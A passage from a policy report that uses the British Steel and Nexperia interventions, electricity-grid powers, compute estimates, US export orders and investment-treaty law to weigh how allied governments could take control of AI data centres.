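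Officials would find it even harder to stop a model that they merely thought was dangerous. They would need evidence of an imminent incident affecting a hospital, a bank or another critical asset. As in Canada and Norway, a forecast of harm would probably not be enough.

Reserving a third of the campus would take about 480 megawatts, which would cost about $4 billion a year to provide at Epoch AI's rate. The government could use Part 3A to obtain some computing power in a crisis. If an attack disabled hospital systems, for example, the minister might order the cluster's operator to host replacements for 20 days at a time. But the Act, like the constitution, requires the government to pay reasonable compensation if it acquires property. Neither Part 3A nor section 32 covers an ordinary shortage of computing power. In a major war, Parliament could pass a broader law, as it did in 1939.

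The treasurer might be able to require a foreign company to reserve computing capacity for Australian researchers as a condition of approving its lease or purchase of land, on the ground that their access serves the national interest. Queensland may have even more influence while it decides whether the campus can be built, but its review is examining electricity and water and does not appear to consider computing time for Australians.

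## How governments took control of British Steel and Nexperia

No allied government is known to have seized an AI data centre by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from two industrial companies with Chinese owners. In April 2025 British ministers took over the running of British Steel, whose owner, Jingye, was about to let its blast furnaces go cold. The government ran the steelworks for fifteen months and then nationalised the company. In September 2025 a Dutch minister barred the chipmaker Nexperia, owned by Wingtech, from moving its technology, staff or equipment without permission. The minister suspended the order after seven weeks, during which China stopped exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers began to run short.

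### Fifteen days from no power to a new law

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe have the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. Jingye bought the company out of insolvency in 2020, and by early 2025 it was reporting losses of £700,000 a day. On 24 March the government offered £500 million towards replacing the furnaces with electric ones. Jingye rejected the offer the next day and said it would consult its workers on closing the blast furnaces.

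The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026), by Britain's public spending watchdog, records that on 28 March officials advised ministers not to stop the closure. They saw no affordable way to keep making steel there, and had neither a budget nor a legal power to intervene. Three days later, officials learned that cancelled orders and diverted cargoes had left the site days away from its minimum stocks of raw materials. A blast furnace has to run continuously, and restarting one that has cooled is difficult and expensive. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but by 10 April it had not reached an agreement with Jingye.

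On Friday 11 April ministers announced that they would recall Parliament from its Easter break. Both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the next day, and it took effect at once, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025). The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that this was the first Saturday sitting during a recess since the Falklands War in 1982, and that Parliament passed the bill without amendment.

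Parliament debated the law for a single day, but ministers had been preparing for longer. Officials had considered emergency legislation in October 2024 and costed their options again in March. Still, the government got a law letting it run the plant only fifteen days after advice that it had no power to intervene.

### The powers in the Act

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* applies to steelmakers and the assets they use in England. A minister can give a company notice if it appears that particular assets have gone out of use, or may do so, and the minister considers their continued use to be in the public interest. This test is much easier to meet than the one in the cyber security bill, because the minister does not have to find a risk to national security.

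After giving notice, the minister can direct the company and its directors to use the assets in a particular way, hire staff, appoint officers, make payments, or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings. If they disobey, or there is a risk that they will, section 3 of the Act lets the minister step in, and officials can then do anything the company could do to keep the assets in safe use. They can enter the premises by force, block the sale of equipment, sign contracts and manage the business. They can also demand help from anyone who is on the premises or deals with the company. The law treats their actions as the company's own, and the state can recover its expenses from the company or the rest of its group.

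Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse risks up to two years in prison. A parent company also commits an offence if it deliberately hinders its subsidiary from complying. The minister can also ask the High Court for an injunction. Nobody can sue a person over what they did to comply. Ministers may set up a compensation scheme, but the Act does not oblige them to.

A law like the steel Act for data centres would give ministers the step-in power that the cyber security bill lacks. But ministers could not use an exact copy of that Act to stop a dangerous AI model, because every direction must serve the "continued and safe use" of the assets. A minister could tell an operator to run its machines more safely, but would struggle to justify a complete shutdown.

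### Running a steelworks

On the day the Act passed, the business secretary instructed British Steel to maintain the furnaces, report daily and admit officials. Jingye's representatives lost access to the site and to the company's accounts. Government officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY were in Scunthorpe that evening, and British Steel announced an interim chief executive two days later. A shipment of raw materials reached the nearby port of Immingham on 15 April, but on 25 April the works had only one day's supply of iron ore pellets above the minimum. The next ship arrived five days later.

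By the end of January 2026, ministers had issued 17 instructions about the furnaces, safety, the workforce and funding. The government's site management team had only ten posts, because British Steel's workforce of about 4,000 kept making the steel. Output fell short of the plan almost every week, partly because the equipment was old and earlier owners had spent too little on maintenance.

The intervention had cost £377 million by then. Raw materials accounted for £209 million, wages for £57 million, energy for £32 million and advisers for £15 million. The government treats its funding as a loan, with no interest rate or repayment schedule, and the National Audit Office saw no sign that British Steel could repay it. By 18 June the funding alone had reached £555 million, according to *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee's summary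 of a report by MPs.

In January 2025 officials estimated that closing the British Steel plant could cost the local economy up to £802 million in lost output over five years, and that £253 million of public aid could cut this loss to about £302 million. Ministers have since spent more than twice the £253 million on keeping the plant open, and it still loses money. The estimate leaves out some national benefits of keeping it open, such as a domestic supply of railway track. British Steel provides 80% of the steel needed by Network Rail, which runs the tracks.

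The takeover worked as an emergency measure because the government could buy the raw materials the plant lacked, and the people who knew how to run the furnaces already worked in Scunthorpe. The government bought £17 million worth of materials from two suppliers in April. Jingye had controlled the company's money and purchasing, but once officials took over both, it had no technical means of stopping the furnaces.

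### From control to ownership

Jingye owned every share in British Steel throughout this period. In February 2026 ministers were still looking for a "pragmatic, realistic solution" with the company and would end the directions once they reached one, according to the Department for Business and Trade's statement *British Steel* (2026). The talks failed, and on 13 May the business secretary told MPs that a nationalisation bill would follow the next day, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State* (2026) records.

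The bill let ministers nationalise any steel company in the United Kingdom if that was in the public interest, and provided for an independent assessment of compensation, according to the government's press release *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*. It became law on 15 July 2026 (UK Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*).

By the next day the state owned British Steel. Ministers had made the transfer outside working hours, and the regulations took effect before Parliament had seen them. The junior minister Blair McDougall apologised for this in the House of Commons and cited commercial and diplomatic sensitivities, according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026). He also said that the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn, and that compensation "could be nil" because the company had been losing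 money for some time.

Jingye had started consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China by June, before it lost the shares. China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026) puts the 2020 purchase price at about £53 million, although the holding company's accounts show a cash payment of £30 million. Jingye says it then invested heavily in the plant. It has also spoken of recovering up to £711 million that British Steel owes it, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *British Steel brought back under UK govt control*.

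Jingye called the compensation on offer "virtually zero", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). It was still demanding payment for all its losses in late August (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026). The dispute appears to have produced no settlement or award by early December.

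The Public Accounts Committee concluded in September that the emergency law had given the government time but had not made British Steel profitable. The government was still spending £1.3 million a day on the company and could not give the committee even a rough estimate of the final cost.

### The Dutch order

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Many cost only a few cents, but a modern car contains hundreds of them. Wingtech took control of the company in 2019. In 2022, British ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to make Nexperia sell most of its stake in a chip plant in Newport, Wales.

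In December 2024, the US government put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. On 29 September 2025, it extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, and so to Nexperia. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had said that June that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. It said it had evidence of serious failings in how Zhang ran the company, and feared that Europe would lose technology and production capacity to China.

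On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. Parliament had passed the law in 1952 to let ministers secure essential goods to prepare for war or another emergency, but no minister had used it before. For up to a year, Nexperia and its subsidiaries worldwide could not change their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission. The minister could also block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe. Ordinary production could continue. The public learned of the order only on 12 October.

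The Dutch order gave the minister a veto, whereas the British Act let officials manage British Steel. Wingtech kept its shares, and the Dutch state appointed no managers and paid none of Nexperia's bills. An order like this costs a government very little, but it leaves the government dependent on the company's managers to keep the business running.

Wingtech lost control of Nexperia through a separate court case. Dutch law lets the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, intervene in a company when there are good reasons to doubt that its leaders are running it properly. Nexperia's European executives asked the court to act. They complained, among other things, that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more wafers than it needed from a Shanghai company he controlled. (Wafers are the thin silicon discs on which factories make chips.) On 1 October the court suspended Zhang.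 After a hearing a few days later, it confirmed the suspension, placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator, and appointed an outside director with a deciding vote.

### The export ban and the car factories

Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent about 70% of its European output to China, largely to its own plant in Dongguan. Workers there cut the wafers into chips, packaged them and tested them. On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting the finished parts. The Dutch order had kept the European factories in place, but customers could not use unpackaged wafers.

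Nexperia then began to split, with its Chinese subsidiary telling employees to follow local managers instead of the head office. In late October the head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the subsidiary had not paid for them. Carmakers could not quickly switch to similar chips from other suppliers because they have to test and approve each new part. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and the supplier Bosch reduced working hours at a German factory.

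China began to let some shipments through in November, after the two governments agreed a wider trade truce at a meeting between President Trump and President Xi. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order, which he called a gesture of goodwill, but he did not withdraw it, so it could have come back into force if talks had failed. The suspension did not return Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's separate measures remained in place.

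The order is hard to judge by this outcome. The European factories stayed in Europe, as the minister wanted, although the court's measures may have done more than the order to keep them there. But the Dutch government does not seem to have expected China to respond so quickly, and companies that had no part in the dispute suffered much of the harm.

### Lawsuits in China and the Netherlands

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech is suing in the Chinese courts. It is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out or helping to enforce what it calls "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch side, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

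A court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, including shares in Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The defendants in the case include three individuals. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

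Nexperia has sued in return in the Netherlands. It seeks an estimated $2 billion from defendants including Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese subsidiary, and has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). It accuses the defendants of building a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

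On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber went further and ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Wingtech's shares had fallen by more than 70% since the start of the year (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

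Fourteen months after the Dutch order, each side has the support of a court whose rulings it can enforce mainly on its own territory. The same could happen with an AI cluster if a court in the host country and an American court gave its operator contradictory orders.

People who obey a host government may also face personal consequences. Jingye has threatened legal action against both British officials and British Steel's managers (Jingye Steel, 2026). The British Act protects people who comply, but only under the law of England and Wales. An engineer at a British data centre who hoped to work in California later, or who held shares in the American parent, might hesitate to help officials take over the centre's machines.

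### New laws and old ones

The British Steel case shows how quickly a government can gain new legal powers when ministers have a majority in Parliament and a visible deadline. British ministers could have used the Civil Contingencies Act, but chose to pass a new law for the purpose, with powers that would not expire after a month. Officials could draft a similar bill for data centres in advance.

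A law passed in a day would suit a dispute that lasts for weeks, such as one over an American operator's plan to close a site on which British hospitals depend, but it warns the owner in advance. Jingye knew on Friday what Parliament would do on Saturday, but it had no practical way to move a blast furnace overnight. An AI company could use the same evening to copy its model weights abroad, erase the local files and cancel the passwords, so secrecy matters more when a government takes over a cluster. Ministers completed the nationalisation of July 2026 out of hours, which would be a better model for secrecy, but Parliament had spent two months debating the powers they used.

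A government that already has a suitable statute can act without such a warning. The Dutch minister did not need a vote, so the order remained secret for twelve days. The Goods Availability Act was 73 years old, and a lawyer advising Wingtech in 2019 would have had little reason to study it. Companies planning data centres in Norway should probably consider the preparedness laws of 1950 and 1951 carefully, despite their age.

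The wording of an old law can also limit how ministers apply it to a new industry. An order against moving AI chips out of the country would closely resemble the Nexperia order, because chips are goods. A law about the availability of goods would be a weaker basis for making an operator serve a particular customer, because computing time is a service. Karremans suspended the Nexperia order before any court had decided how far the 1952 Act reached, so the case does not show how judges would rule on either kind of order.

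### Steps that take place abroad

British Steel and Nexperia turned out so differently largely because of where the work was done. British Steel's furnaces and workers were in Scunthorpe, and the British government could buy ore from other countries. Nexperia's European factories could not deliver most of their chips without a plant in Dongguan that the Dutch government did not control.

An AI cluster in an allied country is closer to Nexperia than to British Steel in this respect, because it usually relies on software, passwords and engineers in the United States. A host government that wanted to use the cluster would have to find out beforehand which steps in running it take place abroad and whether anyone else could perform them. This dependence would matter much less if the government only wanted to shut the cluster down, because it could cut the power without help from abroad.

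The shortages also affected people who had no connection with the dispute about the Dutch company's chief executive, such as Honda's workers in Mexico. Similarly, an AI cluster in Norway may serve customers across Europe, so a sudden interruption could affect hospitals and banks in countries whose governments had no say in the decision.

### Chinese owners and American tenants

The main reason for caution in applying both cases to AI data centres is that the owners were Chinese. The tenants of AI clusters in allied countries are mostly American, and the host governments rely on the United States for defence, intelligence and AI chips. The US government wanted Zhang removed from Nexperia, but it would have opposed a Dutch minister who tried the same thing with an American chief executive.

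McDougall told MPs that the nationality of British Steel's owner had played no part in the decision to nationalise it. Some evidence supports this. The government would have faced the same closure and job losses under any owner, and it has since moved to acquire Speciality Steel, a struggling producer that was not Chinese-owned. But when the Indian company Tata closed its blast furnaces in Wales in 2024, the government gave it £500 million towards an electric furnace and did not take control. Tata, unlike Jingye, had agreed to a plan, and Scunthorpe's furnaces were the last in the country, so the comparison does not prove that nationality mattered. It does suggest that a government will try hard to reach a deal with an owner it trusts before taking control.

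Compensation would also be different, because British Steel was losing so much money that a valuer might reasonably find it worthless. A working AI cluster can cost billions of dollars, and its owner could cite the rent that tenants pay as evidence of its value. Unlike Jingye, an American owner could not bring a claim under an investment treaty, because Britain and the United States have none that allows companies to do so. It could still sue in the British courts under the European Convention on Human Rights and ask the US government for help.

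Both governments also wanted to keep production going, the British at the Scunthorpe steelworks and the Dutch at chip plants in Europe. We can learn little from either case about a government that wants to halt a dangerous training run that the company insists on continuing, or one that wants a third of the machines for its own scientists.

The closest parallel to British Steel would be the bankruptcy of a data centre's operator. If the company running a British cluster ran out of money and the machines were about to shut down, ministers could pay for the electricity, keep the local staff and look for a buyer, much as they did at Scunthorpe. The American tenant might well welcome this, since it would want its computing power back.

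## What a government gains by taking a data centre, and how the owner can respond

A government might take control of an AI data centre to stop the work there, inspect it, use the chips, or obtain the model weights. To stop the work, it only needs to control the electricity. For the other aims it also needs passwords, software or skilled people, and the company may keep some of these in another country.

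| Aim | What the government needs | What a host state can usually compel | What may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the work | Control of the power supply, or an operator who cooperates | Disconnection from the grid, a shutdown by local staff | Copies of the model running elsewhere |
| Inspect the work | Entry to the building, logs, passwords, someone who understands the system | Entry, documents, interviews with local staff | Logs and engineers abroad |
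| Use the chips | Power, cooling, staff, software, administrator passwords, spare parts | Entry, power, sometimes local labour | Remote engineers, software updates, new parts |
| Obtain the weights | The stored files or the running machines, and usually decryption keys | Seizure of the disks, keys held by people in the country | Keys held abroad, files the owner has deleted |

A government's aims in taking a data centre can conflict. A careful company encrypts its model weights on disk and decrypts them only inside the running machines. If officials cut the power, the chips' memory empties and only the encrypted files remain. Officials who want the weights, or evidence of what a model was doing, should therefore leave the machines running and first disconnect the network so that nobody abroad can delete anything. But if the cluster checks its passwords with a server in California, disconnecting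 it may lock out the local staff too.

Without a password, inspectors can still count the chips and measure how much data leaves the building. Training draws power in large bursts and serving users draws it more steadily, according to Cruzes, so an electricity meter may help show which is happening. To learn what a model is being trained to do, inspectors need the logs and someone who can interpret them. Richardson and colleagues mention earlier proposals for data centre operators to keep records of how AI companies use their machines. A government that required such records in advance would probably learn more from them than from a raid.

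Some countries can also compel people to hand over keys. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police and intelligence agencies demand the key to encrypted files they have lawfully obtained. Anyone who refuses risks up to two years in prison, or up to five in a national security case. But a technician at a British data centre cannot hand over a key that exists only on a device in the United States.

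If officials held the chips without the passwords, they might be able to wipe the machines and install their own software, unless locks built into the hardware prevented it. They could then run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The host government would get a useful but weaker model, which it could also have run on rented machines without seizing anything.

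### Cutting off the electricity

A host government can disconnect a data centre from the grid without the owner's help. The switch is often outside the site, and a local company with a government licence controls it. Its engineers can cut the power without knowing which model is running or who rents the machines. An AI law, however, has to define what makes a model dangerous, and an order under it usually works only if the operator obeys. Control of the grid may therefore matter more than any AI statute, if ministers have a legal ground for using it.

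In Britain, the government's power to direct electricity companies is narrow. Under section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989*, a minister can consult an electricity licence holder and then order it to do, or not do, a particular thing. The minister can keep the order secret and does not need a vote in Parliament. But the order must be meant to protect electricity installations or deal with an emergency that may disrupt electricity supplies. If an AI agent were attacking the grid, the minister could probably have the network company disconnect the cluster running the agent the same day. The theft of a model would not qualify, so ministers would need emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act.

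Britain's plan for electricity shortages is too broad to target a single data centre. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) divides customers in each region into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and network companies cut off the blocks in turn for three hours at a time. Disconnecting a data centre's whole block would also black out its neighbours. But a 500-megawatt site would almost certainly have its own connection, which the network company could switch off separately.

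The code exempts some essential sites from these cuts. Organisations have to apply for an exemption, according to National Grid, which runs electricity networks. An exempt data centre would keep its supply in a shortage, but the exemption would not protect it from a targeted order.

Backup generators could keep the machines running for a while. With cooling, the test-case cluster would draw at least 600 megawatts. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need about 3.6 million litres a day, or roughly a hundred tanker loads, and police could stop the tankers at the gate. Section 96 also covers people who generate electricity under a licence exemption, so a minister might be able to order the site to turn its generators off.

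A data centre with its own gas power station is harder to cut off, although someone else usually controls the gas pipeline. Some governments encourage such plants. Since December 2025, Ireland has required new data centres to have generators or batteries that match the size of their grid connection, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, an investor guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The rule protects other customers in a shortage but also makes a site harder to switch off from outside.

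The other four governments could also act through power companies. Norway's cabinet could probably give an order under section 2-5 of the Security Act to the grid company as well as the data centre. Canada's cabinet can control public utilities in a public order emergency, and the Australian minister might be able to give a power company an order under Part 3A. Japan can restrict electricity use only in a shortage.

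### What 100,000 chips could do in a month

A simple calculation shows what the chips might be worth to a government that could use them. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and an experienced team gets perhaps 40% of that in a training run. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so 100,000 chips would perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

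That is enough to train a very strong model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the models.

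The test-case cluster, with the computing power of about 620,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days. A third of the cluster would take about two weeks to do the same work. The 23,000 newer chips planned for Loughton would take seven or eight weeks, longer than the 30 days that one set of British emergency regulations lasts.

The calculation assumes that everything works from the first day. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, an unexpected failure interrupted the work roughly every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Officials would need engineers who could find each fault and restart the run. If a new team reached only 10% of the chips' full speed, the same work would take four months.

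The government would also need training data, software, and the results of many smaller experiments that show which methods work. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the pace of AI research, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to better algorithms. Kaplan's figure supports this, because a company that can build leading models with so little computing power must owe much of its advantage to its methods, which a government would not acquire by taking the building.

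Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that smaller countries can realistically control where and how they run AI models, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. Seizing a cluster would do little to change this. The cluster would be more useful for running existing models, for example to search for weaknesses in hospital software during a wave of cyber attacks.

### The owner's options

The company could move its work abroad. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 3 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte. A 100-gigabit connection could carry that in about four minutes. Finding somewhere to continue the work is harder. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work because it needs many closely linked chips, whereas non-urgent data analysis is easy to move. A company that already runs its service from several countries could redirect users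 to other sites, although the service might slow down.

The owner could also cancel the passwords, stop remote support and withhold software updates. If it had encrypted the weights, it could make them unreadable within seconds by destroying the key, without having to overwrite every disk.

The host government could forbid all of this, but could not easily enforce the order against engineers abroad. A government that expected resistance would have to isolate the cluster before telling the company, which would be difficult if officials needed the company to explain how its network worked.

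The owner still has a lot to lose. Quinn Emanuel's guide points out that a host government has more bargaining power after a company has built a data centre than before, because the company cannot move a campus tied to a particular grid connection. The company can move the model weights, but not the buildings and chips. An owner paying over $4 billion a year for a cluster would probably rather admit inspectors or rent some machines to the state than lose the whole site. The host government may therefore gain more by threatening to cut the power than by cutting it.

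### Orders from Washington

The US government can order an American company to withdraw a service even if the company wants to continue. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

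The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate on future models. The department said it could reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

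The legal basis was doubtful, because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But the models had gone offline at once, and a court victory months later would have been little help to a hospital that relied on them.

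If Norway took over a cluster at Narvik, Washington could use a similar order to stop an American company from serving Norwegian users or handing its weights to the Norwegian government. Washington also has power over the hardware. American export rules already cover the advanced chips and servers in many foreign data centres, as Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The rules can also apply when controlled goods change hands within a foreign country, so Washington might argue that Norwegian officials needed an American licence to take the chips.

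The United States could also refuse licences for replacement parts, so the cluster would slowly shrink as chips failed. A company that repaired the machines without a required licence would risk a civil penalty of up to almost $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A bill in Congress would raise these limits to $1.2 million and four times the value. The government could go further and use sanctions to cut off officials or companies from American banks and suppliers. That would be extreme treatment for an ally, but in 2025 the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, which is in the Netherlands.

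Further cut-offs would also hurt the United States by strengthening the case for European alternatives to American AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States could deny GPS to other countries in a crisis, and Europe spent billions building its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. After the June order, some European politicians described American control over AI models as a "kill switch" and called for European alternatives.

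### When both governments give orders

In 1982 the US government banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France responded by requisitioning the services of Dresser France, which belonged to a Texan company, and ordering it to ship compressors it had already built. Dresser France obeyed, and the US government cut it off from American goods and technology. The US withdrew the measures in November after talks with its allies.

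Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 against the same American ban. The Act, which is still in force, lets ministers forbid companies in Britain to obey certain foreign trade measures. Canada and Australia have similar laws. A British minister might use the Act if Washington ordered an American operator to stop serving British hospitals. The operator's local managers could then tell their head office that obeying Washington would be a crime in Britain. The Act would not protect the parent company from penalties in the United States.

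France won the immediate dispute because the compressors were finished and in France. An AI cluster needs continuing support, so an order to keep it running is much harder to enforce. Britain could shut down an American-run cluster by cutting its power, and the United States could make it unusable by ordering the company to withdraw its software and engineers. The cluster could keep running as before only if both governments at least tolerated it.

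### Courts and compensation

An owner would normally start in the host country's courts, where judges can cancel an order that a minister had no power to make. Judges can sometimes suspend the order while they hear the case, but would probably hesitate if the minister gave a plausible security reason. For most owners, a claim for money is more realistic.

| Host state | Main protection for property under domestic law | Main investment or friendship agreement with the United States | Can an American investor start arbitration under it? |
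|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | European Convention on Human Rights, through the Human Rights Act | None | No |
| Canada | Compensation under particular statutes, including the Emergencies Act; the constitution has no general property right | Trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 | No |
| Norway | Full compensation under the constitution; European Convention | Friendship treaty of 1928 | No |
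| Japan | Just compensation under the constitution | Friendship treaty of 1953 | No |
| Australia | Just terms under the constitution | Free trade agreement of 2005 | No |

Of the countries this report covers, only Britain and Norway are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Its property rule, Article 1 of the first protocol, protects foreigners as well as citizens, but it may not require a government to compensate the owner for a temporary shutdown.

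Foreign owners may have a somewhat stronger claim to compensation than local ones. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights rejected claims by former owners of nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies that the government had paid them too little. It also held that the reference to international law in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights benefits only foreigners. International law traditionally requires fuller payment. An American parent company could cite that ruling, but its British subsidiary would usually legally own the chips, and the court generally expects the company that owns the property to bring the claim. The owner must also go through the national courts first, which can take years.

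### Investment treaties and security exceptions

Many investment treaties let foreign companies take a government to international arbitration without asking their own governments for help. None of the five countries has such an arrangement with the United States. American investors could once bring claims against Canada under NAFTA, and Windstream Energy won C$25.2 million that way after Ontario halted offshore wind projects. The agreement that replaced NAFTA ended this right between the two countries, except for claims over older investments, which companies had to file by mid-2023.

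American technology investors can bring claims against some allied governments under trade agreements. Investors in the online retailer Coupang, for example, have given notice of a dispute with South Korea under its trade agreement with the United States, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. They object to how South Korea treated the company after a data breach.

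A company could try to gain treaty protection by owning its data centre through a subsidiary in a third country. It would have to set this up before a dispute became foreseeable, and some treaties exclude subsidiaries without real business activity. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary shortly before Australia required plain cigarette packets. In 2015 a tribunal rejected its treaty claim as an abuse of rights, because the company could already foresee the dispute when it reorganised.

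Lenders and minority investors may have claims of their own. Britain has investment treaties with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so a fund from either country that helped finance a British cluster might be able to sue even if the American operator could not. To estimate the cost of seizing a site, ministers would need to know who had financed it as well as who ran it.

Some treaties contain an exception for essential security. A tribunal can decide for itself whether a measure was "necessary", but if the treaty allows measures that the government "considers necessary", the tribunal will usually ask little more than whether the government acted in good faith. Tribunals sometimes defer to governments whatever the wording. White & Case cites a tribunal that gave Canada considerable freedom in using the Investment Canada Act to stop an Egyptian company from taking voting control of a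 telecoms business.

The success of a security defence can depend on the treaty and the tribunal, as two claims against India over the same cancelled satellite contract show. India wanted the radio frequencies back, partly for its armed forces. The tribunal hearing Deutsche Telekom's claim rejected India's security defence. Another tribunal, hearing a claim by investors in the satellite company Devas, attributed 60% of the decision to essential security and reduced the damages. Under the second tribunal's reasoning, a government that took a cluster partly for its armed forces and partly for university researchers might owe compensation only for the share taken for the researchers.

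A treaty claim usually leads to compensation rather than the return of the property, and it takes a long time. In 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations sooner than planned, and the Swedish company Vattenfall sought €4.3 billion in compensation. Germany agreed to pay it €1.425 billion in 2021. The chips in a seized data centre would be obsolete after a similar wait.

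## Whether an allied site is as secure as an American one

Host governments can interfere in so many ways that an American AI company might decide to build only in the United States. Whether that would be safer depends on whose security is being considered. The US government mainly wants to keep chips and model weights away from China and other rivals, and to have computing power available for its own use. It would count a British minister's power to shut down an American-owned cluster in Britain as a risk. The company wants to keep its machines running and its weights secret, and its own government can threaten both. People in the host country want their hospitals and banks to keep the AI services they rely on, so they may be safer if their own government can give orders to the site's operator.

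This section compares the 500-megawatt test-case cluster with an identical one in Texas that has the same American operator and tenant. American law also lets the government give orders to companies, and ignoring this would make any foreign site look dangerous.

### Arguments for building with allies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies should build the largest clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, rather than in the Gulf monarchies, which offered cheap energy and plenty of money. He warned that a dictatorship with a cluster on its soil could use its physical access to steal the model weights, or could seize the machines at a decisive moment. Even an unspoken threat to do so, he argued, would give it influence over the United States, much as oil gave exporters influence in the 1970s.

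The British and Norwegian governments could also take control of a cluster, so the case for trusting them is that they are likely to use their powers rarely, under laws that courts can apply, and against the same adversaries that worry the United States. This is a reasonable expectation, but not a guarantee.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule for AI chips that also favoured close allies. Collins and Bronk (2025) summarise its terms in *AI Geoeconomics*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute. The AI Diffusion Rule put 18 allies and partners in its top tier, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Japan and Australia. An American data centre company would have had to keep at least 50% of its computing capacity in the United States, and could have placed no more than 25% outside the top tier. A company with 2,000 megawatts could thus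 have placed up to 1,000 abroad. All of that could have gone to top-tier allies, but no more than 500 to other countries.

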